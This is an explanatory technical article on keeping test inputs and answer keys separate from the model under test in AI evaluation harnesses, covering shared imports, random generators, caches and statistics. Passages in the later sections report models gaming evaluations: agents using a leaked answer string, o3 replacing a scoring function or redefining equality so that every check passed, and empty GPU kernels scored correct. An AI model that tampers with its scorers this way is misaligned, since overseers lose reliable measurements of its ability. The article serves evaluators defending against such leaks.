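# Separating test inputs from the model under test in AI evaluation harnesses

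## What a harness does and how a measurement gets contaminated

An evaluation harness is software that runs tests on an AI model. It loads test data, builds inputs from it, calls the model, scores the replies and reports the results. Academic groups use harnesses to compare models, developers to track their own, and government institutes to find out what a new model can do. A harness is separate from a benchmark, which supplies the tasks, the reference answers and the rule for what counts as correct. A single harness can run many benchmarks.

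The model under test is the model whose behaviour the harness measures, including its weights, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model processes) and serving code. A score is informative about that model only if it depends on the model's replies to the test inputs and on nothing else that passes between the harness and the model. This is hard to guarantee because a harness handles both the questions and the answers, often in the same program that runs the model.

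### One question, from dataset row to score

A multiple-choice question about photosynthesis, for example, might be stored in a dataset as one row with three fields: the question text, a list of four options, and a number that identifies the correct option. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source harness lm-evaluation-harness, describes how such a row moves through the harness.

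A task file specifies how to turn the row into text. It contains a prompt template, which is text with gaps that the harness fills from the row. The filled template contains the word "Question", the question itself, the options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer". The result is the payload, which is everything the harness prepares to send to the model for one test item, including any instructions, worked examples and attached files. Payload code is the part of the harness that prepares it. Another entry in the task file points to the field with the correct option. That field is part of the answer key, which consists of the expected answers and, in other kinds of test, the hidden tests and scoring rules. The model must not receive any of these. Payload code can usually read the whole row, including the answer, so only the template keeps the answer out of the payload.

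The harness then packs the payload into one or more requests. For a chat model, it may first apply a chat template, the model-specific format that marks which parts of the input come from the system, the user and the assistant. Some tools use the word "payload" only for what the harness builds at this step. In lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend*, which covers models accessed over a network, the payload is the body of the network request, which contains the prompt, the model's name, a length limit and a randomness setting.

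With multiple choice the model may not write anything at all. The harness pairs the question with each option in turn and gets back the log-probability that the model assigns to that option as a continuation. For a payload x and an option c made up of tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, this is

log P(c | x) = Σₜ log P(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Suppose the four values are −2.3, −0.4, −3.1 and −4.0. The second is the highest, so B counts as the model's choice. The scorer, the code that compares the model's output with the answer key and assigns a score, finds that B matches and records a 1. The harness gave the model all four options, including the correct one, and had to withhold only the number, from one to four, that identifies the correct option.

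The same question can also run as a writing task, in which the model generates text up to a stop sequence, a filter extracts the letter, and the scorer compares it with the key. In both cases the harness combines any repeated runs of the same question into one score, averages over all items, and prints the average with a standard error. For 600 right answers out of 1,000, it reports 60% with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

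No step in the first half of this route needs the model. Payload code can run without loading it, or can pass its output to a stand-in model, a trivial program with the same interface. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends splitting an evaluation into distinct, interchangeable modules. But it defines modularity as compatibility with many models, which is weaker than isolation because interchangeable modules can still share memory or files.

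### The directions a leak can take

Measurement contamination is any influence between model and evaluation, other than the intended payload and reply, that changes the score. Sorting cases by the direction of the influence helps because each direction needs a different fix.

The most familiar case is an answer key that reaches the model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), encountered this in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the solver has to recover a secret string. A task configuration file accidentally contained one of those strings and was accessible in the test environment, where the models under test found it. The models were running as agents, working through many steps with tools and often executing code, so they could access anything left in their workspace. The fix is to keep such files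 out of the environment.

The model can also influence the payloads by affecting which questions it gets. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software-testing methods, warns that this may happen when one language model writes test cases for another of the same family, because overlapping training data or similar biases could distort the result. It recommends using different model families to write, take and judge the tests. A more ordinary version occurs when evaluators adjust a prompt until a model does well with it. This is legitimate if the goal is to measure the model's best performance, provided the final score comes from other questions. NAAIMES counts tuning on the reported items among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work, and suggests separate sets for exploring, tuning and reporting.

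The model can also affect test inputs through shared state, which is memory, files, settings or random-number generators that two parts of a program can both read or change. Neither part has to send the other anything. Suppose a harness places a few worked questions and answers (few-shot examples) before each test question and picks them with the program's global random-number generator, which the model's text sampling also uses. The examples chosen for the second question then depend on how many random numbers the model used in answering the first. Two models that start from the same seed can therefore get different tests, even though every line of the payload code is correct. Giving the payload code its own private generator prevents this.

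### Training-data contamination is a separate fault

All of the above happens while the evaluation is being set up or run. Training-data contamination happens earlier, when developers train the model on data that includes test items or their answers. CAISI makes the same distinction. It uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent gets information during the test that it was not meant to have. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have leaked through training.

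Contamination through training is currently a large problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models before any training for conversation) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then switched off the usual stopping rules so it would keep writing. They counted a test item as leaked only if the output reproduced its complete question, any options or context, and its reference answer, none of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers then recomputed every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average across the benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

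The recomputed scores are a penalty, not estimates of ability. On HumanEval, ERNIE drops from 100 to 3.66. Since it originally solved every problem, including those that had not leaked, 3.66 is the percentage of problems that had not leaked. How it would have scored on a clean version is unknown.

Even a perfectly sealed harness cannot prevent contamination when the model has already learned the answers in training. The usual remedy is test data that developers cannot access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a trade-press report from July 2026, describes a NIST programme built on such sequestered datasets. The harness can still leak the answers to secret questions, for example if its template prints the answer field.

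The two faults can be hard to tell apart from the score alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes one way to distinguish them in agents. An automatic judge checked runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of agent tasks with hidden tests, for cases where the agent stated a hidden grading rule that had not appeared in its instructions or in any tool output so far. The judge flagged 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Checking the tool output excludes cases where the agent had just read the rule in its workspace, which makes the result informative about training.

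### How much a small leak adds

Let p be the score a model would get on a clean test, and suppose a fraction L of the items leak their answers. If the model always solves the leaked items, and they are otherwise no harder or easier than the rest, the harness reports

(1 − L)p + L

A model with a true score of 60% therefore scores 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62% when 5% of the items leak. The excess is L(1 − p), which is less than L because the model would have solved some of the leaked items anyway. Weak models gain more from the same leak than strong ones.

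| True score | Reported, 1% leak | Reported, 5% leak | Reported, 30% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 24% | 44% |
| 60% | 60.4% | 62% | 72% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 93% |

On a test of 1,000 items, a two-point gain from leaked answers could pass for luck, because the standard error of a 60% score is about 1.5 points. With 10,000 items the standard error falls to half a point, but the leak still adds two points. If only one of two equally good models picks up the leaked answers, that gain is enough to make it look better.

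Measured leaks vary widely in size. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched stored evaluation logs at CAISI for runs that had succeeded by cheating, and their figures are all lower bounds. Runs that used improperly obtained solutions made up 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The highest figure, 4.8%, came from an internal version of the security benchmark CVE-Bench, where runs instead satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task.

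At the other end, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined tasks in which a model has to find the right source file from a bug report. Of 199 benchmark reports, 63 (31.7%) contained the path or name of a correct file word for word. If models always used this information, a true score of 60% would be measured as almost 73%. Whether this counts as a leak is debatable. The rate was nearly as high, 28.6%, in a control group of reports from outside the benchmark, so people who report bugs often just name the file. It is a leak if the test is meant to measure searching, but much less clearly one if the test is meant to reproduce everyday bug fixing. Dropping the affected reports doesn't give a clean score either, because the remaining ones were shorter (172 words against 328) and came from a different mix of projects. This breaks the formula's assumption that leaked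 items resemble the rest.

Leaks do the most damage when they help one side of a comparison more than the other. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) compared ways of telling an agent that its request to a recipe service had failed, including a plain-English diagnosis and the same diagnosis with a machine-readable fix attached. In an early version the two roughly tied, but the plain-English messages already contained the fix. The prompts also included notes that the task's author had written to define success, such as that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. With both leaks removed, the machine-readable version led by 36.7 and 40.0 percentage points on two Anthropic models. On a third model, gpt-4o-mini, it led by 13.3 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 30 attempts per condition.

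### What harnesses look like in practice

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 open-source harnesses as software. They started with a community-maintained list, added projects found by keyword search on the code-hosting site GitHub, and kept those with at least 500 stars and recent activity. They derived a common workflow from the documentation and, where necessary, from the source code or a trial run. They then collected 19,638 issues, the public reports in which users describe bugs, request features or ask questions. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model calibrated against their labels sorted the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations.

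The workflow has five stages. Provisioning installs the software and sets up access credentials. Specification loads the model, the test inputs, and the reference answers or judges (models that grade other models' replies). Execution runs the model, Assessment turns its output into scores, and Reporting presents them.

Specification accounts for 41.4% of the issues. It is also the stage where the photosynthesis question, its answer key and the model would all enter the program, and 77.2% of the harnesses can load a model's weights locally. Missing features and poor documentation make up 59.9% of the issues in that stage, and the study counts reports without weighing how serious they are, so the 41.4% is not a rate of leaks, or even of bugs. Silent faults are probably underrepresented, since people report what they notice. A bug in a metric once caused lm-evaluation-harness to give a model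 near-perfect scores on a whole group of summarisation tasks, and a user discovered it only by comparing the output with published results.

Only five of the 57 harnesses (8.8%) offer regression alerting, which compares new results with earlier ones and raises an alarm when a score falls. A leak pushes scores up, so repairing it would be more likely to set off the alarm than the leak itself. An isolation test would catch the leak, because it is an automated test that fails when a forbidden dependency or flow of information appears between payload code, model and scorer. None of the 34 techniques that Zhao and colleagues catalogued is an isolation test.

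## Building test inputs without loading the model

An isolation test needs a rule to check, and for test inputs the rule is short. The payload for an item may depend on the version of the dataset, the prompt template and a random seed, and on nothing that belongs to the model under test. Written as a function,

payloadᵢ = f(D, T, s, i)

where D is the dataset version, T is the template (including any fixed instructions and the number of few-shot examples), s is the seed and i is the item's position in the dataset. The model is not among the arguments. If an evaluator runs f once for each of two models and compares the resulting files, they should match byte for byte.

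The dataset version matters because maintainers correct errors without changing the dataset's name. The seed fixes every random choice, such as the order of the answer options or the selection of few-shot examples. The harness has to make these choices. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns users of its harness, Inspect, not to use a model's sampling for random assignment. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) makes replies more varied, but it doesn't make every label or ordering equally likely.

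A harness can easily break the rule by accident. If it drops few-shot examples until the text fits the model's input limit, models with short limits get a different test, even though no answer leaks. Chat templates differ between models by design, so the rule can only cover the text before the harness applies them. Some tests need inputs that depend on the model, such as a conversation in which each question follows up on the last reply, so the rule can't hold for them as stated.

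### Request objects in lm-evaluation-harness

lm-evaluation-harness separates the code that builds test inputs from the model by using a small data object called an instance, which represents one request. Tasks create instances, and a separate model class consumes them. *Entry Points*, from EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the harness, contains the code that runs an evaluation.

The harness first seeds the random-number generators and creates the model. It then loads the tasks and builds every request for every item, one task at a time. It sorts the requests by type and passes each batch to the matching method of the model class, which returns one response per request. The harness attaches the responses to the requests, and scoring begins. According to a comment just before the scoring code, it is safe to delete the model from that point.

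EleutherAI's *LM Base Class* lists only three methods that a model class must supply. The first takes pairs of a context and a continuation and returns the log-probability of each continuation, as in the photosynthesis example. The second returns the log-probability of a whole text. The third takes a context and generation settings and returns the text that the model generates.

The harness builds all the requests before it sends any, so the model's answer to one question can't change the payload of the next. The code that picks few-shot examples also has its own random-number generator and seed, which fixes the shared-generator fault in the earlier example.

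The harness still falls well short of the rule. Both halves usually run in one process, which loads the model's weights before it builds any payloads. Unless the user supplies a task manager (the component that loads tasks), the harness creates one and copies the model's arguments into its metadata. That metadata is passed to the function that downloads a task's data, so a task could load different data for different models. The code that builds requests also reads the current process's index and the total number of processes from the model object, which it needs to divide the items among parallel copies. Those values should affect only where an item runs. But when the user turns on chat templating, the same code calls the model's own template function and reads its tokenizer's name, which makes the model an argument of f.

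The request-object design makes it possible to follow the rule but doesn't enforce it. A developer who wants to enforce it can start from the base installation, which, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*, includes no model backends (the code that runs a particular kind of model). Users add those as optional extras, so a machine can have the payload code without being able to run a real model.

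### Sample identifiers in MLPerf's LoadGen

MLPerf is a family of industry benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems run AI models. The model is usually fixed while the hardware and software around it vary, so the benchmarks test a whole system. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which LoadGen, the program that drives the test, is separate from the system under test.

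At the start of a run, LoadGen signals the system to load a set of samples into memory. The system reports when it is ready. LoadGen then issues queries one at a time, at regular intervals, at random moments or all at once, depending on the use the test imitates. Each query consists of sample identifiers. In a translation test, for example, the query contains the number of a sentence, not the sentence itself. The system looks up the sample, runs the model and returns the output, which LoadGen can log with its timing. After the run, a separate script reads the log and checks the accuracy.

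LoadGen thus never handles a payload. *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings*, from MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, describes it as "NOT aware of the ML model it is running against". According to the same list, LoadGen also has no information about the input and output formats or how to score accuracy. Reddi and colleagues wanted this separation because it let them add a new traffic pattern once and have it work for every model and system, and because it made auditing easier. Many of the rules on timing and query arrival are in code that the companies entering the benchmark do not write. Those companies may not submit results from a locally modified LoadGen, and the program can check whether its source code has changed.

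These companies write everything on the other side of the boundary, which includes the sample library that loads and prepares the data and the system under test that runs the model. The company being measured therefore turns the identifiers into inputs. This is almost the reverse of lm-evaluation-harness, where the evaluator's code builds the payloads and the model class only receives them.

MLPerf addresses this gap with rules. In its stricter division, preprocessing must be equivalent to a reference version, and accuracy must stay close to the reference model's. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the reference accuracy is 76.46% and the minimum is 75.70%. The rules prohibit caching and any optimisation that relies on knowledge of the test data. They also prohibit optimisations that exploit LoadGen's implementation, because a fixed seed determines the traffic pattern in advance. Anyone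 who has the dataset, the code and the seed can predict any test with reproducible inputs. Peer review and compliance tests help enforce the rules.

LoadGen also has a network mode, which adds a component called the query dispatch library. All communication between LoadGen or the sample library and the system under test must go through this component and then across a physical network. The company also writes the dispatch library, but MLCommons forbids the library to run inference, do timed preprocessing or batch queries. The sample library may compress the data with approved methods to reduce transmission time, but the time the system spends decompressing it counts towards the result.

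The separation lets MLPerf leave input preparation out of the measured time. The 2019 rules gave a system 15 milliseconds to classify an image in the server scenario, so spending 5 milliseconds decoding the file would have used up a third of the limit. Reddi and colleagues concede that a benchmark of the whole system should ideally count such work, but they left it out because they saw no neutral way to include it. For example, a device with a built-in camera can receive images in memory in the ideal format, while a server that receives compressed images from the internet has to decode them first.

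### Saved payloads and stand-in models

If the code that builds test inputs doesn't need the model, an evaluator can check the inputs before the model runs. The evaluator can read a sample, search the inputs for the reference answers, and compare them with those from the previous release of the harness. EleutherAI's harness has an option that prints an example dataset row with the input built from it, which is enough to catch a template that prints the wrong field. Another option stores the built requests for later runs, with a label derived from the tokenizer or chat template so that a model with a different format doesn't receive them by mistake.

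Saved payloads also let evaluators replay a test. NVIDIA's AIPerf, a tool for measuring the speed of model servers, can resend the contents of a saved payload file verbatim. If a score changes after a harness update, the evaluator can send the old payloads to the same model and score the replies with the new code. If the old score returns, allowing for ordinary variation between runs, changed inputs caused the difference.

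Payload code can also run on an ordinary computer, without the accelerators (graphics or AI chips) that large models need. A stand-in model is enough to test the rest of the harness. EvalScope, another evaluation framework, uses a stand-in called MockLLM in its *Custom Model Evaluation* documentation to show developers how to connect a new model. Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes a mock server that needs no accelerator. It has the same network interface as a real server and gives consistent replies after an adjustable delay.

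Different stand-ins for the model reveal different faults. A stand-in that always answers "B" should get a score equal to the share of items whose correct answer is B, and any other score points to a fault in the harness. An echo server sends back whatever it receives, which shows what arrived after the harness packed and transmitted the payload. NVIDIA's guide to extending AIPerf uses an echo server as its first exercise. Neither stand-in shows how a real model's tokenizer or length limit will treat the text, so a few runs with the real model are still necessary.

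In *Initial proposal for model lazy loading*, a proposed change to Hugging Face's evaluation harness lighteval, JoelNiklaus tried to let users score saved predictions and load the model only when no saved predictions were available. But scoring required the harness's objects for the test items, and at the time the harness could not build those without an initialised model, although JoelNiklaus remarked that "the tokenizer would be enough". Users who had already saved every prediction would therefore still have had to load the model's weights to score them.

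### The statistical gain from using the same items

Identical payloads also make comparisons between models more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions:

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. It is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If each model gets its own independently drawn questions, ρ is zero and the last term disappears.

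Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73% on 1,000 items. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.45 and 1.40 points. With independently drawn items, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.45² + 1.40²) ≈ 2.0 points

and the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With the same items and a correlation of 0.6, it is

√(1.45² + 1.40² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.45 × 1.40) ≈ 1.3 points

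and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.5, which excludes zero. To reach that precision with separate items, the evaluator would need about 2,500 per model.

With a correlation of 0.6, both models get about 633 of the 1,000 questions right and both get about 203 wrong. Those 836 questions don't help the evaluator determine which model is better. The comparison depends on the other 164, of which B alone solves 97 and A alone solves 67. When each model has its own questions, the evaluator can't set the uninformative ones aside, and differences in difficulty between the two sets add noise.

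A correlation of 0.6 is a little generous. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5 for models of similar ability. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 0.2 to 5.8, which only just excludes zero. Below a correlation of about 0.42, the three-point lead is no longer significant at the 5% level.

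Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the replies, since a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, scores have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different without pairing and about 8 points with it. If the evaluator also averages over many attempts at each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

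The paired formula requires the results for each item, or at least the correlation. A reader who has only two published averages and their standard errors must use the unpaired formula, even if both laboratories used the same questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a collection that implements both formulas. Both also assume that the items are independent draws, which several questions about one passage are not. When Miller corrected for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error of a single model's score roughly tripled.

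The gain in precision requires only that both models get the same items. The payloads must also match so that differences in the prompts don't contribute to the difference in scores. Suppose B's prompts contain a formatting instruction that A's lack, and the instruction raises B's score by two points. The paired interval still runs from 0.5 to 5.5, because the formula doesn't account for a prompt that helps only one model. Pairing then gives the evaluator more confidence in a difference that is partly due to the prompt.

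### The case for prompts that belong to the model

Hugging Face's lighteval, by contrast, moved prompt building into its model classes in 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, an earlier version of the documentation, these classes took lists of request objects, much as in lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face's *Refacto and remove bloated code* describes a rewrite that removed this layer. Each model now has its own prompt manager, which builds the prompt and has settings for different kinds of prompt. The model's configuration now includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and whether to use a chat template. The model class receives the test item as an object called a Doc and turns it into a prompt.

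The developers rewrote the code mostly to make it easier to maintain. The old code had accumulated layers that made work harder for users and contributors, and a single way of handling prompts, replies and metrics would leave less code to maintain. They also wanted to support more complex benchmarks, including ones with images or several turns of conversation, and to offer better tools for inspecting results. They reported that all the existing tests passed with the same expected values, which is decent evidence that the rewrite didn't change the tested behaviour.

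There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement besides tidiness. A chat model's prompt eventually has to follow that model's format, and the model's own code is what handles the format. Someone choosing a model for a product may also care more about how each candidate performs with prompts that suit it than with a common prompt. For that purpose, a common prompt could even be unfair if it suits one model better.

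But the change makes it harder to interpret a difference in scores. Two models with different system prompts in their configurations are now tested on different inputs under the same benchmark name, and a reader has to compare the configurations to find out. The change also affects who receives the answer key. Every metric now computes its result from only the Doc and the model's response, so the Doc must contain whatever the metric needs as a reference, and the model class receives the same Doc. The network's weights still see only the prompt that the prompt manager builds, but the code that keeps the answer out of that prompt is now on the model's side, where a developer adding a new model might change it. With request objects, that developer's code would receive a finished context and would not need the rest of the row.

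A harness could follow the rule and keep most of the convenience, for example by having the payload code produce a neutral list of messages and leaving only the final formatting to the model class. Lighteval may be moving away from its own machinery, since the project's current documentation, Hugging Face's *Lighteval*, lists Inspect as the preferred backend.

### Separating by module, process or network

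The easiest way to separate test inputs from the model is to put the payload code and the model class in different modules of the same program. Requests pass between them as ordinary function calls, debugging is simple, and the model can return log-probabilities or anything else the harness can use. However, the two modules share memory, settings and installed libraries, and only the programmers' discipline keeps one from reading the other's data.

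Building the payloads in a separate process ensures that they share no memory with the model. One program builds the payloads, writes them to a file and exits, and another loads the model and reads the file. A payload can't include a reference to a live model object or a template function, because the second program receives only the data written to the file. The developer has to define a file format, keep the two programs compatible and store the payloads, which may be large for image or long-document benchmarks. The two programs can use different sets of libraries, which helps when a new model needs a version that the payload code can't use.

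Processes on one computer can still share information through files on disk. For example, lm-evaluation-harness can cache model replies at a location the user chooses, and it looks up each reply by the type and contents of the request, without the model's name. If an evaluator gave two models the same location, the harness could credit the second model with the first one's answers to identical requests. Using a separate cache for each model prevents this.

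A network boundary separates test inputs from the model most completely. MLCommons (2026) says the load generator and model server in the traditional MLPerf design ran as "a single local process with shared dependencies", and presents a replacement called MLPerf Endpoints. In the new design, the system under test is a web address, and a separate client sends it queries. The client uses several worker processes so that its own speed doesn't limit the result, even on very large systems. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* dates the first demonstration release to 19 March 2026 and adds that outsiders can reproduce the results. MLCommons made the change mainly for realism, since most companies now use generative models over a network. It doesn't present the change as a defence against leaks, but the change has that effect because the client and server no longer need to share any library.

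Calling the model through a server also has greater drawbacks. The measured response time may include network delay. If another company runs the server, the evaluator loses control of the test questions, and the company can change the model behind the address between runs. The evaluator also sees only what the interface returns. EleutherAI supports log-probability tasks, including multiple-choice ones, only on completion interfaces, which continue a given text, and not on chat interfaces. On a chat interface, the photosynthesis question would have to run as a writing task, which also tests whether the model states its choice in a form that the filter can read.

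Sending payloads over a network also does not guarantee that they are the same for every model. EleutherAI's client for remote models has a tokenizer setting that defaults to the model's name, so the harness can run the model's own tokenizer even when the weights are on a remote server.

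## How shared imports and a shared process leak information

When payload code and a model class run in one Python process, they share every module the process has imported, including the random-number generators, settings and caches inside those modules. Most of this sharing comes from import statements.

### What a Python import does

The first time a program reaches `import helper`, Python searches a list of directories for a module with that name. It creates a module object, adds it to a table shared by the whole process, and runs the file from top to bottom. A function definition at the top level only creates the function. Other top-level statements take effect immediately, so an import can read a configuration file, change a setting or draw a random number. Python handles any imports inside the file the same way.

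The next time any part of the process imports `helper`, Python finds it in the table and returns the same object without running the file again. Two parts of a program that import the same module therefore share one object, and if one of them changes a value in it, the other reads the new value. The side effects of an import also happen only once, when the process first imports the module.

Payload code can load a model library through a chain of imports without naming it. Suppose the payload code imports a helper module for a function that trims spaces. The same module has another function that shortens text to a model's input limit, so it imports a model registry, a table that maps names to model classes. To fill the table, the registry imports every file that defines a model class, and one of those files imports PyTorch, a large library for running neural networks, at the top. Running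 the payload code therefore loads PyTorch and runs its import-time code, even though a developer reading the payload code sees only the import of a text helper.

Registries are common because they let a user choose a model by name. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Model Backend*, a developer who adds a model includes a line that registers its class, then imports the new file in the `__init__.py` of the models package. Python runs a package's `__init__.py` before loading anything else from the package, so importing any file from the models package also runs every import in that `__init__.py`. If a model file imports a large library at the top, the library loads immediately, but if the import is inside the class's constructor, the library loads only when someone creates that model.

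Loading a library takes a few seconds and some memory, but it leaks information only if one of its side effects reaches a payload or a score. Still, the import chain is easy to break. The developer can move the trimming function into a module that imports nothing related to models, or have the registry store file names as text and import only the model the user requests. An automated import check can then catch the chain if a later change reintroduces it.

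### A random choice that depends on an import

Python's `random` module has one global generator per process. Suppose a harness seeds it with 0 and draws five few-shot examples from 100 solved questions. It gets items 49, 97, 53, 5 and 33. If one model needs a library that calls `random.random()` once during its import, perhaps to name a temporary file, and this import happens between the seeding and the draw, the harness gets items 97, 53, 5, 33 and 65 instead.

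```python
import random

random.seed(0)
random.sample(range(100), 5)     # 49, 97, 53, 5, 33

random.seed(0)
random.random()                  # one extra call during an import
random.sample(range(100), 5)     # 97, 53, 5, 33, 65

sampler = random.Random(0)       # a private generator
random.random()                  # no longer matters
sampler.sample(range(100), 5)    # 49, 97, 53, 5, 33
```

The generator produces a fixed stream of 32-bit numbers for each seed. To pick an item out of 100, Python takes the top seven bits of the next number, which gives a value from 0 to 127, and discards anything above 99. With seed 0 the first value is 108, so the first pick, 49, comes from the second number. A call to `random.random()` before the first pick uses up both of these numbers, so all the picks move up by one place.

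Both draws include four of the same five examples, but in different positions. The change might raise or lower the model's score unpredictably. If the harness puts the same five examples before every question, adding questions won't average out the effect. If it uses the generator to choose the questions, the two models answer partly different sets of questions, and the comparison loses some of the precision of pairing.

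The module table makes this fault harder to find. Suppose two models, A and B, both need the library, and an evaluator tests them in turn in a single process, reseeding with 0 each time. Python imports the library during A's evaluation, so A gets the draw that begins with 97. The library is already in the table when B is tested, so its top-level code doesn't run again and B gets the draw that begins with 49. If the evaluator later reruns B alone to check a surprising result, B gets the draw that begins with 97, and the evaluator can't reproduce its original score.

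A private generator for the sampler, like the one in lm-evaluation-harness, removes the dependence, as the last three lines of the example show. But that harness seeds the global generators before it creates the model, so if a task shuffles its answer options with Python's global generator, the order of the options can depend on how many random numbers the model's setup used. Reseeding just before the shuffle also works, but it can fail if someone later adds code between the two steps. NumPy and PyTorch have their own global generators, so payload code that draws from them needs the same care. Deriving a separate seed for each item from the run's seed and the item's position is safer still, because dropping one item then doesn't change the random choices for the rest.

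### Settings and library defaults

Environment variables are named settings that a program receives from the operating system when it starts and can change while it runs. Suppose the code for one model sets one that puts a shared download library in offline mode, so that it won't fetch the weights again. If the dataset loader uses the same library, it reads whatever copy of the dataset is on the disk, which may lack corrections that the other models' test includes. The harness can prevent this by specifying the exact dataset version and stopping if the file's checksum doesn't match. It can also start the payload code with a fixed list of variables.

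Library defaults can also affect the scorer. PyTorch has a default precision for decimal numbers, and code that loads a large model may lower it to 16 bits to save memory. If that code doesn't restore the old value, a scorer that later converts answers into PyTorch numbers works at the lower precision. The common 16-bit format rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so the scorer would accept 2,048 when the correct answer is 2,049. Specifying the required precision in the scorer, or comparing whole numbers as integers, avoids this problem.

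Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, point out that the order of elements in a Python set depends on a hash function, which has had a random seed by default since version 3.3. Payload code that collects answer options in a set of strings can therefore list them in a different order each time the program starts, even when no model is involved. Sorting the options before use makes the order reproducible.

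### Replaced functions

Any module in a Python process can replace a function in another module, and all code that calls the function through its module then gets the replacement. Libraries do this at import to work around a bug or add a log entry, for example. Suppose a model library replaces Python's standard function for writing JSON (a text format for structured data) with a faster one. The standard version writes "é" as a six-character code by default, while the faster one writes the letter itself. The model now receives different text in any payload that contains JSON with accented letters, and its score may change slightly.

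The model under test can also replace functions if the harness runs code that the model wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives two examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), both from automatically scored programming tasks it had given to OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3's code replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success. In the other, it redefined equality for its output, so that the scorer's comparison with the correct answer always returned true. The scorer's source code was unchanged in both cases, so reading it would not have revealed the fault.

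A harness that must share a process with model code can save its own references to important functions before that code loads, then restore the originals after each task. This protects reasonably well against accidents but poorly against code that looks for a way into the harness, since that code can reach the saved references too.

### Two files with one name

Python looks up modules by name and takes the first match in its list of directories. When a developer runs a script, the script's own directory usually comes first, so a local file called `anthropic.py` can hide, or "shadow", the installed package `anthropic`, the client library for Anthropic's models. The lm-evaluation-harness instructions for new models forbid giving a model's file the same name as an installable package, so the file can be called `anthropic_llms.py` but not `anthropic.py`.

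Shadowing normally causes an error, because the local file lacks functions that the caller expects. It is more dangerous when either file would work. Suppose a benchmark and a model's code each include a file called `templates.py` with a function for formatting questions. Python stores whichever version is imported first in the module table, and both the benchmark and the model's code then use it. The payload code might then format every question with the model developer's template, and the score would partly reflect how well that template suits the model. Putting each file in a package with a distinctive name prevents this.

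### Caches

A cache stores a result under a key and returns it when the same key comes up again. It leaks when the key leaves out something the result depends on. For example, payload code might shorten the few-shot examples to fit a model's input limit and store the shortened text under the benchmark's name. If a model with a short limit runs first, a later model with a longer limit also gets the shortened examples and may score lower than it would have alone. Including the length limit in the key prevents this, as does emptying the cache before each model runs.

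A complete key can still fail if part of it has the wrong value. lm-evaluation-harness separates saved requests for different chat formats using a label from the `tokenizer_name` property. The developer of each model backend writes this property, so the protection depends on code from the model's side of the boundary. If the property returns the same name for two formats, the harness can reuse requests saved for one format with the other.

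### Results left in accelerator memory

When a program allocates memory on a graphics processor (GPU), the block often still contains data from its previous use, since clearing it would take time. PyTorch also keeps freed blocks and reuses them within the same process. This is harmless as long as every program writes its output to the block before anything reads it.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a benchmark where that assumption failed. KernelBench has 250 tasks in which a language model writes kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. The evaluation code compares each generated kernel's output and speed with those of a reference implementation. Some generated kernels did nothing, but the evaluation code marked them correct because it read their output from a memory region that still held the reference's correct result. They also got excellent speed scores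 because they did no work.

Overwriting the output region with a wrong value before the kernel runs closes this channel. Varying the inputs doesn't close it if the reference runs first, because the reference then leaves the right output for each new input. The Stanford group also recommends comparing measured speeds with the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any kernel timed at less than that has skipped some of the work. This check catches the empty kernel after it has run, but it doesn't close the channel.

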